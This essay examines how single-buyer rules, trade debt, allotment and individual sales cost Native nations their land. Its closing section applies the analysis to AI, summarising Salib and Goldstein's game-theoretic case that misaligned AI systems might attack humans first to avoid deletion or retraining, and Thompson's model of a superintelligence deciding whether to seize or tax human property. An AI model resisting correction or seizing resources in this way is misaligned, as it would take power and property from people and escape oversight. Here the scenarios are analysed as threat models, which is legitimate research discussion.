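|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee, 1788 | about 0.5 cents | about 3 cents promised to Massachusetts for the exclusive right to buy |
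| Seneca, 1797 | about 3 cents | about 8 cents paid to Massachusetts for the same right |
| Sac and Fox, 1804 | 0.5 cents | 60 cents, the commission's value for the western part |
| Quapaw, 1824 | 2.4 cents | 85 cents, the commission's value |

The Seneca sale shows most directly what the single-buyer rule was worth. Investors spent about 11 cents an acre in all. Nearly three-quarters of that went to Massachusetts, and the Seneca received 3 cents. If anyone had been free to bid, a buyer willing to spend 11 cents could have offered all of it to the Seneca. The land may have been worth less than that, since speculators overpaid for a lot of land in the 1790s, but 11 cents is what these investors actually spent.

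## Debt and dependence as routes to a sale

A nation that may sell its land to only one buyer can still refuse if it can live without what the buyer offers. Many eastern nations could have refused easily in 1700 but found it much harder by 1800, partly because of a century of trade in furs and deerskins. Hunters mostly traded by choice and usually gained from it, but the trade also changed what they could fall back on if they later refused to sell land.

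### How a good trade can weaken a later bargain

Suppose a family has 80 a year to live on without a trader and 100 with him. It trades, and its children learn to use guns instead of making bows. A generation later, the family has 110 with the trader but would have only 30 without him. Trading has left it better off every year. But a threat to end the trade once put 20 a year at risk and now puts 80, so the family will give up much more to keep trading.

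Credit makes the threat more pressing. Say a hunter needs $100 of powder, cloth and tools each autumn. A trader advances them, and in spring the hunter repays him with 200 deerskins at 50 cents each. Then deer become scarcer and the price of skins falls to 40 cents. The hunter now brings in only 150 skins a year, which repay $60. The trader keeps lending, because the hunter can't get any skins without powder, and the debt grows by $40 a year. After five such years, the hunter owes $200 before interest, more than he could repay with three years of skins. He has nothing else the trader wants, but his nation has land that could be sold to settle the debt.

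The Choctaw, who lived in what is now Mississippi and western Alabama, went through most of this sequence. They began trading deerskins for French guns, cloth and metal goods after 1699. By the early 1800s, deer were so scarce in Mississippi that Choctaw hunters had to cross the Mississippi River to find them (O'Brien 2001, *Mushulatubbee and Choctaw Removal*). Trade debts were growing at the same time. Chiefs also had reason to keep goods coming, because they held their position partly by giving them to relatives and followers.

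Their main creditor was a firm of Scottish merchants based in Spanish Florida. By 1795 the firm had a near-monopoly on trade with Native nations in the Southeast, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Panton, Leslie & Company*. At its height it took in about 250,000 deerskins a year at Pensacola. By 1800 its Native customers in several nations owed it more than $200,000.

Scarce deer and easy credit probably explain more of the debt that the Choctaw ran up before 1805 than falling deerskin prices do. The best-documented fall in prices came only in 1808, when an American embargo on foreign trade made deerskins almost unsaleable and the government told its own traders to stop shipping them to the ports.

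### Jefferson's letter to Harrison

The best-known evidence that American officials meant to exploit such debts is a private letter from President Thomas Jefferson, *To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803*. Harrison had just received authority to make treaties north of the Ohio River. Jefferson told him that official letters dealt only with particular occasions, while this one would explain the whole system.

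Because game was scarce, Jefferson wanted Native families to take up farming, spinning and weaving. He expected that they would then see little use for their large forests and would sell them piece by piece to buy what their farms needed. To encourage these sales, the government would expand its trading houses, the public stores it had run since the 1790s. Jefferson would be pleased if "good and influential individuals" ran up debts, because he had observed that people who owed more than they could pay became willing to clear the debt with land.

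Under Jefferson's plan, the government's trading houses would sell at cost. Private traders, who had to make a profit, would give up, and the government would be rid of them without offending the Indians. American settlements would gradually surround the Indians, who would either become citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. He thought they would be much happier as citizens.

Jefferson wanted peace with the Indians and told Harrison that it was essential to "cultivate their love". But he also presumed they could see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If any nation went to war, he wrote, the United States would seize its whole country and drive it across the Mississippi as an example to others. The government offering to trade was therefore confident that it could win a war.

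Jefferson was in a hurry to buy land because he expected French troops to occupy New Orleans at any moment. With the French nearby, he wrote, Native nations would "immediately stiffen against cessions of lands". He understood that a second power in the region would give the sellers a better fallback.

Jefferson closed by insisting on secrecy. He wrote that the Indians especially must not learn of the plan, and that for their own interests and tranquillity it was best that they see "only the present age of their history". The document is unusually clear evidence of unequal foresight, because Jefferson had forecast what would happen to the sellers over several decades and wanted to keep that forecast from them.

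The secrecy seems to have achieved little, at least in the South. Five years later, Jefferson told the Senate in *Special Message* that the Indians had a deep impression that Americans were "constantly forming designs on their lands". He wanted to remove this impression by letting them offer land themselves. By then, debts had led the Choctaw to make such an offer.

### The Treaty of Mount Dexter

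Around 1803 John Forbes, who by then ran Panton, Leslie and Company, was trying to collect more than $40,000 from the Choctaw. AccessGenealogy's *Jefferson, Mixed Bloods and Frontier Defense* explains that he had realised he could not compete with the American government for Choctaw deerskins. Forbes suggested that the Choctaw give his firm land, as the Creek had done with Spanish permission. The United States refused this but was willing to buy land itself, so that the Choctaw could pay the firm in cash.

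Because only the government could buy Choctaw land, the firm could not take land as payment for the debt and resell it to settlers. To be paid, it had to wait for the Choctaw and the United States to agree on a sale. This gave the British firm a strong interest in an American land purchase, though its earlier partners had urged Native nations to resist such purchases.

When a Choctaw delegation came to Washington, Jefferson repeated their explanation that they owed a great debt to their merchants and had "nothing to pay it with but lands". He told them that the United States had never paid so large a sum for Native land. He wanted land along the Mississippi and had turned down offers of land elsewhere.

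At about this time, the secretary of war, Henry Dearborn, suggested valuing Choctaw land at fifty times the value of the furs and skins that the nation took from it each year. This rule left out what the land would yield as farms, and it meant that the price would fall as the number of deer fell.

The United States and the Choctaw signed the treaty at Mount Dexter, in Choctaw country, on 16 November 1805. The Choctaw chiefs refused to sell land on the Mississippi because their people were too attached to it. They instead offered a strip further south, running from the Natchez district almost to the Alabama River. Jefferson estimated it at about five million acres, while other figures range from about four to six million. The treaty, *A Treaty of Limits between the United States of America and the Choctaw*, sets out what the government would pay.

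| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts to merchants and traders, and damage to property by Choctaw individuals | $48,000 |
| John Pitchlynn, for losses and as a mark of the nation's esteem | $2,500 |
| The Choctaw nation | $3,000 a year in goods |
| Three leading chiefs | $500 each, and $150 a year each while in office |

The treaty does not name the firm or say how much of the $48,000 was for debts. American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805* puts the firm's claim at $46,000. If the Choctaw paid this in full, the firm received about 91 percent of the $50,500 lump sum due to the nation. Some Native sellers in the region did not use such payments to clear their debts, so the firm may have waited longer for part of its money.

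The lump sum comes to about one cent an acre on Jefferson's estimate of the area. If the nation's annual goods are valued at twenty years' payments, as the Indian Claims Commission valued a Sac and Fox annuity, the price rises to about 2.2 cents an acre and the firm's share of the total is about 42 percent. The Choctaw therefore got more than debt relief, but they sold far more land than the debt should have required. At the $2 an acre that the government charged settlers, 23,000 acres would have covered the whole $46,000. Even at 19 cents an acre, the present value of $2 received forty years later with a 6 percent discount rate, they would have needed to sell only about 242,000 acres, or 5 percent of the cession.

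Some people who helped arrange the sale also gained from it. Pitchlynn, the United States interpreter, witnessed the treaty, as did Samuel Mitchell, the American agent to the neighbouring Chickasaw. Mitchell's two daughters by a Choctaw woman had 5,120 acres set aside for them. The chiefs would lose their payments if they lost office, but a new chief might also have wanted American goods to give away.

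Jefferson shelved the Choctaw treaty because his commissioners had bought the wrong land. He sent it to the Senate only in January 1808, when trouble with foreign powers made him want more militiamen along the southern border. He reported that the Choctaw and their creditors were "still anxious for the sale". The United States had been able to wait more than two years for a better use of the land, while the Choctaw still had a debt to settle.

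The Chickasaw made a similar bargain in July 1805. Their leaders first told American officials they had no land to sell, according to Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government*. The American agent then "discovered or revealed" that members of the nation owed trading companies more than $20,000. The government cleared $20,000 of the debt in return for 2.25 million acres, about 0.9 cents an acre.

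### Skilful sellers

In *The Roots of Dependency* (1983), the historian Richard White argues that the market economy and liquor destabilised Choctaw society, and that overreliance on the deerskin trade led to ecological collapse. On his account, the Choctaw were destitute before the United States removed most of them to the West in the 1830s.

In *The Poor Red Man and the Great Father* (2003), Stephen Van Hoak argues that White took Choctaw speeches too literally. Chiefs often told European officials that they were poor, ignorant and unable to clothe their families. White saw this as evidence that the Choctaws had become dependent by 1772, but Van Hoak found the same language throughout their diplomacy, including a plea of poverty to the English in 1751. Choctaw speakers called the French or British king their father because a Choctaw father owed his children kindness and gifts but had no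 authority over them. The officials took the word as a promise of obedience.

The Choctaw also benefited from competition between the European empires. In 1729 a chief complained to a French official that a trader gave only twenty bullets for a deerskin, while the English gave twice as many. Half a century later another chief told the British that Spain was offering presents too, and that whoever gave the most would be "the most Regarded". When the British cut back on presents, warriors robbed traders and refused to pay what they owed. Creditors could not safely press the Choctaw for payment, because the Choctaw might take their trade and their warriors to a rival empire.

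*From Power to Profit*, a dissertation on the lower Mississippi Valley between 1763 and 1803, finds that such diplomatic gifts of guns and powder subsidised deerskin production. Spain accepted a border with the United States in 1795, and its influence in the region then declined to almost nothing. With fewer empires competing for Choctaw friendship, hunters presumably had to buy more of their equipment or borrow for it.

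White and Van Hoak disagree mainly about how poor and adaptable the Choctaw were. Van Hoak has a good case, since many Choctaw took up cotton, cattle and commerce, and some grew rich. But his own account shows how their bargaining position could collapse without any loss of skill. They had done well by playing rival powers against each other, which became impossible once only one was left.

Choctaw leaders kept bargaining after that. At a treaty council in 1801, Robert McClure, a man of mixed Choctaw and European descent, asked for a cotton gin and a blacksmith. He also asked that the tools belong to the nation even if the blacksmith left, and that the Choctaw receive a true inventory of all presents "that we may know when we are cheated". In 1819 the chief Pushmataha told American officials that the western land they were offering was so rough it had bruised his feet. Five years later, when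 they wanted to buy some of it back, he praised it warmly. When asked why, he said he had been buying the first time and was now selling.

Leaders could also have good reasons to sell. In the conference paper *Dispossession and Integration*, Nichols (2017) argues that the Chickasaw drove shrewd bargains and gained from their cessions. They received commercial rights along new roads and help with farming. When the government paid off old debts, Chickasaw merchants could borrow again on better terms. Some of these gains went to a small elite, while others spread more widely.

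Some debt sales may have been good decisions at the time, but they could still leave the sellers worse off later. O'Brien thinks the important question about the Choctaw chiefs is whether they realised that success in the American economy would make them more dependent on the United States. After a sale, a merchant with better credit can borrow more, but the nation has less land left to pay his debts if he cannot.

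### How much was planned

Jefferson did not create most of the debts that led to these sales. Panton, Leslie and Company's customers already owed the firm more than $200,000 before he became president. The Choctaw sold millions of acres largely to settle debts that AccessGenealogy traces mainly to Ben James, a white trader who lived among them, and his family.

AccessGenealogy argues that historians have misread the letter to Harrison as proof of a scheme to drive people into debt. It finds no such policy in hundreds of letters between officials and the managers of the government's southern trading houses. The Choctaw house allowed very few debts, and Dearborn told the manager of the Chickasaw house to refuse credit in ordinary cases.

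The official letters don't mention a plan to create debt, but that is weak evidence against one, since Jefferson told Harrison that he was keeping the larger plan out of them. Dearborn's order also made an exception for "men of note and distinction", who sound very much like the influential individuals Jefferson hoped to see in debt. The trading houses' actual lending is better evidence, because if they lent little, they can't have caused much debt, whatever Jefferson hoped.

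The government's trading houses may also have helped bring about the sale by selling at cost, which convinced Forbes that his firm had no future in the Choctaw trade. A trader has reason to be patient with a good customer's debts while he expects to buy skins for another twenty years, but he wants his money once he plans to leave. The government could therefore turn an old debt into a land sale by competing with the lender, without lending anything itself. Jefferson predicted in his letter that private traders would withdraw, but not that they would call in their loans as they left.

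Officials certainly took advantage of these debts. In May 1803 Jefferson urged the governor of Mississippi Territory to press for land on the Mississippi "as steadily and strenuously as they can bear". By July, five months after Jefferson wrote to Harrison, the agent to the Choctaw, Silas Dinsmoor, was already corresponding with the same governor about land sales to satisfy traders' debts. Ordinary trade probably caused most of the borrowing and much of the loss of game. The government's choices had more influence on who could buy the land, which land it would accept and how little it had to pay.

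### Harrison's treaties and Tecumseh's objection

Harrison began his purchases in 1803 with the Kaskaskia, as Jefferson had suggested. Jefferson had also proposed sending someone to stay in the chief's village "as if on other business" and gradually raise the idea of a sale in conversation. According to Owens, in *William Henry Harrison and the Louisiana Purchase*, the resulting cession angered the Sac, Fox and Kickapoo, who believed that some of the land was theirs. They could not see how a group of about thirty people could sell so much of Illinois without asking anyone else.

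Harrison's treaty with the Sac and Fox in November 1804 raised the same problem within a single nation. After the killing of the squatters, the Sac and Fox councils sent a delegation to St. Louis led by the village chief Quashquame, but it had no authority to sell land. Under Sac and Fox custom, a sale required an invitation to negotiate, a council, a public announcement and a chance for the women, who did most of the farming, to give their views. Quashquame and four others signed away a huge area for $2,234.50 and $1,000 a year without any of these steps.

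Failed trade does not explain why the Sac and Fox sold, since they brought about $60,000 worth of furs to St. Louis that year. If only a tenth of these came from the ceded land, its price under Dearborn's rule of fifty years' furs would have been $300,000. Owens thinks the signers probably did not realise they were making a permanent sale, since the treaty let them go on living and hunting there for as long as the United States owned the land. They may also have signed because they feared war or hoped to free a prisoner they had brought with them. The councils considered the treaty invalid, but treated it as settled because they thought resistance would mean war.

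Yearly payments then gave the government another kind of influence. Owens describes them as both a way to establish peace and "a means of control". Jefferson told the Senate that the Sac and Fox treaty would help the United States govern Indians "by Commerce rather than by Arms". A nation that relied on its annual goods had something to lose whenever it refused a request, as the Quapaw found when their payment came late in 1824.

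In September 1809 Harrison bought another large area of land at Fort Wayne, in Indiana. Leaders of the Delaware, Potawatomi, Miami and Eel River nations signed in return for goods and yearly payments, and the Wea and Kickapoo agreed separately later that year. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh, who was building an alliance of many nations, rejected the sale.

Tecumseh confronted Harrison at Vincennes, the territory's capital, in August 1810. He argued that the land belonged to all the Native nations in common and that no single nation could sell any of it without the consent of the rest, so the chiefs who signed at Fort Wayne had no right to sell it on their own. Harrison replied that the nations had always been separate peoples with different languages, and that the Miami had been free to sell their own land.

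Tecumseh's claim was open to challenge as a description of past practice, since many nations had recognised boundaries and had sold land separately for generations. It was stronger as a proposal for how to bargain. Suppose two nations each get 100 from hunting in the same forest, and a buyer will take the whole forest if either of them signs, paying 30 to each one that does. A nation that signs gets 30. A nation that refuses gets 100 if the other also refuses, and nothing if the other signs. Each should therefore sign if it thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to sign, even though both would prefer to keep the forest. If a sale required both to agree, neither would have to fear losing the forest by refusing.

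In May 1803 War Department officials learned that the Creek, Choctaw, Cherokee and Chickasaw might form a confederacy to negotiate together. They wondered "whether we ought not to oppose" it, because it would make the nations more formidable and less afraid of war. They preferred that each town control its own land, which would have created many more sellers.

Tecumseh took his argument to the southern nations in 1811, but the Choctaw did not join him. Three years later Pushmataha, one of the three leading chiefs who had signed at Mount Dexter, led warriors on the American side against the Creek and the British.

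## Individual consent and collective loss

Tecumseh objected to one Native nation selling land that others depended on. The same problem can arise within a nation once each household owns a plot and may sell it to an outsider. A household that sells at a good price is better off, but its neighbours may lose part of what made their own plots worth keeping.

### Ten households

Suppose ten neighbouring households each have a plot worth 100 to them. Some of that value comes from the neighbours, because the households share a pasture, watch one another's animals and settle disputes in their own council. Each time a household sells to an outsider and leaves, every remaining plot becomes worth 8 less to its owner. A buyer visits the households in turn and offers each one 5 more than its plot is then worth to it.

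| Sale | Value to the seller | Price | Loss to the households that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 105 | 72 |
| Second | 92 | 97 | 64 |
| Fifth | 68 | 73 | 40 |
| Ninth | 36 | 41 | 8 |
| Tenth | 28 | 33 | 0 |
| All ten | 640 | 690 | 360 |

All ten sell willingly, and each gains 5 by selling. But the group has sold land that was worth 1,000 for 690. Its members gained 50 from their own sales and lost 360 from their neighbours' sales. Only the first seller ends up better off than before the buyer came.

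Better foresight would not protect a household that has to decide alone. If it expects the other nine to sell, it knows its plot will soon be worth 28, so it should accept 29 today. If all ten expect this and the buyer offers everyone 29 at once, he gets the whole settlement for 290, less than the 690 that the households got when they thought only of the present.

If the households can sell only together, they will refuse anything below 1,000, and the buyer's usual premium brings the price to 1,050. A joint sale also rules out buyers who value the land less than its owners do. Someone who values the whole settlement at 800 would not pay that price. If he can buy one plot at a time, he pays 690 in total and gains 110, even though the land was worth 200 more to the people who left than it is to him.

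A veto has a similar effect. If any household can block a sale, the first seller must compensate the other nine for their loss of 72, so the price must be at least 172. The second sale needs 156, and the lowest acceptable prices for all ten again add up to 1,000. But one stubborn household can stop a sale that the other nine want, or demand most of the gain for agreeing to it.

The example assumes that sellers ignore their neighbours' losses, that the households make no agreement among themselves, and that outsiders make the remaining plots worse. The loss need not be as large as 8. With a premium of 5, the group loses whenever each sale costs every remaining household more than about 1.1. But a newcomer who opens a shop or helps pay for a road might make the other plots more valuable, and separate sales could then leave everyone better off. "Value" here means what a plot is worth to the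 household living on it, which can fall while the market price rises.

### The Dawes Act

In 1887 Congress began to divide reservations that Native nations held in common into individual parcels, a policy called allotment. The law, reproduced in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, let the president order the division of any reservation he thought suitable for farming or grazing. The head of each family received 160 acres, single adults and orphans received 80, and other children received 40. These amounts doubled on land fit only for grazing. People could choose their own parcels, but a federal agent could choose for anyone who had not done so after four years.

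Under the act, the government could divide the nation's land without the nation's consent, and members could not opt out. The government held each parcel in trust for 25 years, during which any sale was void. The owner or heirs would then receive a fee patent, a deed giving full ownership. With it, they could sell or mortgage the land, and the county could tax it.

Reformers saw private property as the way to assimilate Native people, while land speculators and western politicians wanted the land for settlers, so both groups could accept the end of collective landholding. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, attribute the trust period to the reformers, who feared that new owners would sell too cheaply. In 1901 President Theodore Roosevelt called allotment "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass". The collective loss was an aim of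 this policy, unlike in the case of the ten households, who never intended it.

The Burke Act of 1906 weakened the reformers' safeguard. It let the secretary of the interior issue a fee patent before the 25 years ended to anyone he judged "competent" to manage their own affairs. In practice, local agents made most of these judgments.

### What happened to the land

Two sets of figures show that Native nations and their members lost more than 60 percent of their land between 1887 and 1934, the year Congress ended allotment. Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* gives 136.4 million acres for 1887, and an official table in Wilson's *Indian Land Problems* gives 52.1 million for 1934. The more familiar figures, 138 million and 48 million, appear in FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*.

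Most of the lost land had never belonged to an individual Native owner. Once every tribal member had a parcel, the government treated the rest of the reservation as "surplus" and opened much of it to settlers. FEMA attributes most of the total loss to surplus land. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* attributes a loss of 27 million acres to later laws that opened individual parcels to sale. That is about 30 percent of the total, so the ten-household example can explain at most about a third of the loss.

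Under the Dawes Act, the sale of surplus land was supposed to be a collective decision that required the nation's consent and a vote of Congress. But a nation whose members had just received small farms was not as free to decide as ten households choosing whether to sell together. From about 1890, the government also often acted as a trustee instead of buying the surplus outright. It credited the nation only when settlers bought parcels, so the nation bore the risk that some would go unsold. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of such land without the nation's consent.

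### What counted as consent

The best evidence that owners sold individual parcels willingly comes from the first two years of the Burke Act, when owners applied for fee patents and the Indian Office approved nearly all of the applications. *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) reports that in 1908 the office found that 60 percent of the people with new patents had already lost their land. Many of them presumably wanted to sell, but the figure does not separate sales from foreclosures.

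Some applications were fraudulent. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, the superintendent, his clerk and a land dealer induced two dozen people to apply. They filled in the forms, vouched for the applicants' competence and charged them for the service. The Otoes who signed had agreed to something on paper, but even a fully informed seller would have had the same complaint that the Delaware had about the Walking Purchase.

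Other owners never applied. The Indian Office issued over 32,000 fee patents from 1906 to 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and McMillen estimates that it issued about 10,000 of them without the owners' consent. If these were average in size, they covered about 1.3 million acres. Most date from after April 1917, when the Indian Office declared that everyone of half or less Indian "blood" would get a patent automatically. The agent at Round Valley in California expected so much anger that he kept the plan secret.

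A forced patent left the land with its owner but exposed the owner to property tax, which many could not pay. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in a 1928 statement, "We didn't have the money so had to sell our land." She also had debts to pay. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax and then defaulted. A Citizen Potawatomi man learned in 1926 that his land had been sold for unpaid taxes, though nobody had told him he had a fee patent.

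In the land records, Tsomah's sale would look much like a sale by someone who wanted to trade a farm for a shop. But the county had no right to tax her. The Supreme Court had held in a similar case in 1912 that a promised tax exemption was property that Congress could not take away. In *Bordeaux v. Hunt* (1985), a federal court accepted that some holders of forced patents had sold or mortgaged land to pay these unlawful taxes, and that speculators and merchants had cheated others.

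Several Coeur d'Alene men in Idaho refused both the patents and the tax. In June 1920 one of them, Morris Antelope, complained to the federal agent, H. D. Lawshe, that "the whole tribe was not consulted and no council was held". Lawshe answered that a council had no say, because the law dealt with each individual according to his competence. He wrote that a year-long meeting of all the Indians in the country would not change the law "in a particle". Three years later a federal appeals court ruled for the owners, because they had neither applied for the patents nor accepted them.

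The ruling helped few other people. Charles Burke, who had written the 1906 act and now ran the Indian Office, decided that anyone who had accepted or mortgaged a patent had consented to it. That included people like Hattie Clifford of the Pine Ridge reservation, who had signed for her patent because her neighbours said she would otherwise lose the land. Congress allowed some cancellations in 1927 and 1931, but only on land that the owner still held, and about 470 patents were cancelled. Most of the land had already been lost by the late 1930s, when a Justice Department lawyer wanted evidence of "the conscious surrender of a known right" before he would infer consent.

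So allotment is a poor test of whether willing sales alone can break up a community. But it did remove the community's power to refuse, which let buyers and tax collectors deal with owners one at a time.

### New Zealand's Native Land Court

New Zealand also turned collective title into individual title, but without first giving every family a plot. Under the Native Lands Act of 1865, a new court decided who owned each block of land under Maori custom and issued a certificate of title. The court could name no more than ten people on the certificate, even if hundreds had rights in the block. For blocks of more than 5,000 acres it could name a tribe instead, but it seldom did. The people named could then sell the land without asking the others or sharing the money with them.

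This was worse for the others than the sales in the ten-household example, where everyone was at least paid. In 1873 the legislature told the court to list every owner. Buyers could then buy shares from one owner after another and ask the court to divide off the part they had bought. This process was much closer to the example. But the court cannot account for most of the Maori loss, because the Crown had already bought nearly all of the South Island by 1865.

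### Ngo's argument about autonomy

In a March 2026 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that people who reason in economic terms tend to overlook autonomy. He defines it roughly as a lack of reliance on others, or the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. Families, communities and nations can have it as well as individuals. Each of his three reasons for thinking that economists miss autonomy is relevant to allotment, although he was not writing about allotment.

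One claim is that economics struggles to connect the interests of individuals with those of larger groups. The example of the ten households seems to support this, since each calculates correctly and the group still loses, but the example is itself ordinary economics. Economists call a cost that a trade imposes on people outside it an "externality", and the hard part is knowing how large that cost is.

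A family selling a farm in 1915 could hardly have set a price that accounted for the later effects on the reservation. Such sales, along with the opening of "surplus" land to settlers, left many reservations a chequerboard of Native and non-Native land, which still makes them difficult to govern. According to *The Legacy of Allotment* (Christensen and Tatum, 2019), the Supreme Court has since relied on the effects of allotment to shrink reservations and reduce the authority of tribal governments. Tribal members who never sold any land therefore also lost some of their power to govern themselves.

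Ngo also argues that economists usually assume people pursue their interests at each moment, which leaves out threats and commitments. He writes that political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. One reader objected that economists can handle commitments by studying repeated games, and another that academic economics has already absorbed many of these ideas. Still, considering the worst case explains the danger of a fee patent well. In 1912 the agent at Crow Creek, in South Dakota, saw no reason to want one, because an owner could use trust land in the same way. That was nearly true in a good year, but in a bad year a county or a lender could take land held under a fee patent, though not land held in trust.

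Ngo also argues in the essay that a land tax forces a community that lives mostly on what it produces to find something to sell. Such a community owes little income tax because it earns little money, but it owes the land tax however little it earns. This closely fits Tsomah's case and shows how a tax can push a family into the market even when no one has offered to buy its land.

Ngo's last reason is that economists treat everything as having a price, whereas some things protect a group only if they are not for sale. He gives the example of a country that gives up some territory and then finds it harder to convince its neighbours that it will defend the rest. When a reader brought up the sales of Louisiana and Alaska, he replied that he meant a homeland next to a neighbour who might want more, and admitted that he had no clear example of such a sale.

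The Native cessions only partly support his argument. Nations that sold land did face demands for more. But settlers moved in, thinned the game and wanted the next valley, and that is enough to explain the demands, whether or not the sellers had also lost a reputation for refusing.

### Members who want to sell

A group can protect its autonomy by restricting its members' autonomy. Someone who wants to move to a town, pay a doctor or start a business may need to sell land or borrow against it, and a council that can forbid this has a great deal of power over them. Foner observes that settlers saw land as a source of personal independence, while most Native societies put kinship and communal loyalty first. But members could disagree with their society, and McMillen does not count most of the 32,000 fee patents as forced. Ngo's definition covers both people and groups, so it does not settle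 whose autonomy should prevail when the two conflict.

Land can be worth much less when its owner is unable to sell it. When Congress ended allotment in 1934, it left millions of acres permanently in trust, often next to plots already held in full ownership under fee patents. Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare the two kinds of plot within neighbourhoods two miles square. In 2012, crops covered about 11 percent of the average trust plot, and about 4.5 percentage points more of nearby plots in full ownership. They estimate that full ownership adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre, before subtracting the cost of the investments that produce the gain.

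Banks will not lend against land they cannot seize. Many reservation families live in mobile homes partly because a lender can repossess a mobile home but not a house built on trust land. Inheritance makes matters worse, because heirs cannot sell the land and divide the money, or borrow to buy one another out. One 40-acre tract in the Dakotas had 439 owners by 1987, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent.

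But federal law, not their nations, had trapped them. Dippel and colleagues found that since 1974, building on tribally owned land has grown about as fast as on fully owned plots, and faster than on individual trust plots. This counts against the idea that collective ownership held people back. The neighbourhood comparison also cannot detect harm that affects every plot in an area, as may happen if sales to outsiders weaken a tribal government. And a well-used plot may no longer belong to the family that received it.

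Full ownership could even help a community stay together. In 1838 Native communities in Michigan told officials they objected "entirely" to moving west. Of roughly 8,000 people, only 651 went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money saved from treaty payments. They may have managed to stay partly because settlers wanted land in Michigan less than land in Georgia.

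Members can also have a right to leave without a right to sell to anyone they like. Between 1993 and 2006, Mexico gave farmers in its communal villages full title to their plots but let each village decide whether outsiders could buy them. In the ten-household example, the nine households that stay would lose 72 between them if the first plot went to an outsider. If the plot is worth 100 to one of their own families, they could together pay up to 172 for it. The first household could then leave with more than the outsider's 105, and the others would keep their neighbourhood.

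They would need the money, however. The Dawes Act kept the proceeds of surplus land in the US Treasury at 3 percent interest, and Congress decided how to spend them on the nation's "education and civilization". So a nation could be owed a large sum for its lost land and still be unable to buy a farm from one of its own members.

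## Whether stronger parties keep their bargains

A nation that sold part of its land had to rely on the buyer to respect its title to the rest. Some writers on AI think people could rely on much stronger AI systems to respect their property, because the systems would gain more from trade and secure property than from theft. They disagree about what this would require of people. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think people would need to supply useful work. The economist Henry Thompson thinks people would need to be able to produce something worth taking. Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, thinks owning property could be enough.

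### Turning conflict into repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. Under present law such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the owner. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, and people who realise this have a reason to strike before it does.

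| Humans | AI systems | Result for humans | Result for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | Ignore | 5,000 | 0 |
| Ignore | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | Ignore | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000. If they had left each other alone, each would have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

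A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might help, but only under narrow conditions. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to people, they would have to give the systems more than 1,000 of that to make obedience more attractive than revolt. They would also have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the systems alone. A transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions, but if the attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer could.

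Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, every such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and a court can punish anyone who cheats. An attack could bring at most 5,000 but would end the trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack could bring.

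The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that peace is less secure than the argument suggests. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If a long future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should choose trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

The model also treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein think that dropping this assumption would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than the attack. For trade to be worth more than the attack, the loss of value per exchange has to stay below 0.06 percent. Parties that trade thousands of times a year could easily stay under that limit, but a government and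 a nation that sign one land treaty every ten years could not.

The argument also depends on AI systems continuing to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AI systems did every task better, because the systems' time might be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. They accept that trade in resources alone would protect people "only until the resources were reallocated". A nation that sells land is in much the same position, because the buyer has a reason to keep dealing with it only while it still has land the buyer wants. Salib and Goldstein also leave out systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

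There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved one side buying up the land that the other lived on.

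### What a superintelligence might leave behind

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a system far more capable than any human that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc that people own. If a government can punish theft, and loses less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the system will buy the zinc. If no government can punish it but people can move to a rival system's territory, it will take only part of their zinc to keep them from leaving. Even without rivals, it may prefer taxing people to taking everything, because miners who lose everything stop mining. If it will have only one chance to take anything, people can mine just enough for themselves and demand payment in advance for more.

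Thompson derives a condition for when the system will hold back. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year if it has done so, and *T* what it gets every year by taking a moderate share. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain next year relative to the same gain this year. It will take the moderate share if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

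If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the system holds back as long as *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can make backups of itself and doesn't have to die.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would happen only if enforcement, escape and patience all failed. This is fairly reassuring, but some of the outcomes he counts as better are grim. Under the tax, people get nothing in return. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate people if this increased what it could take from them.

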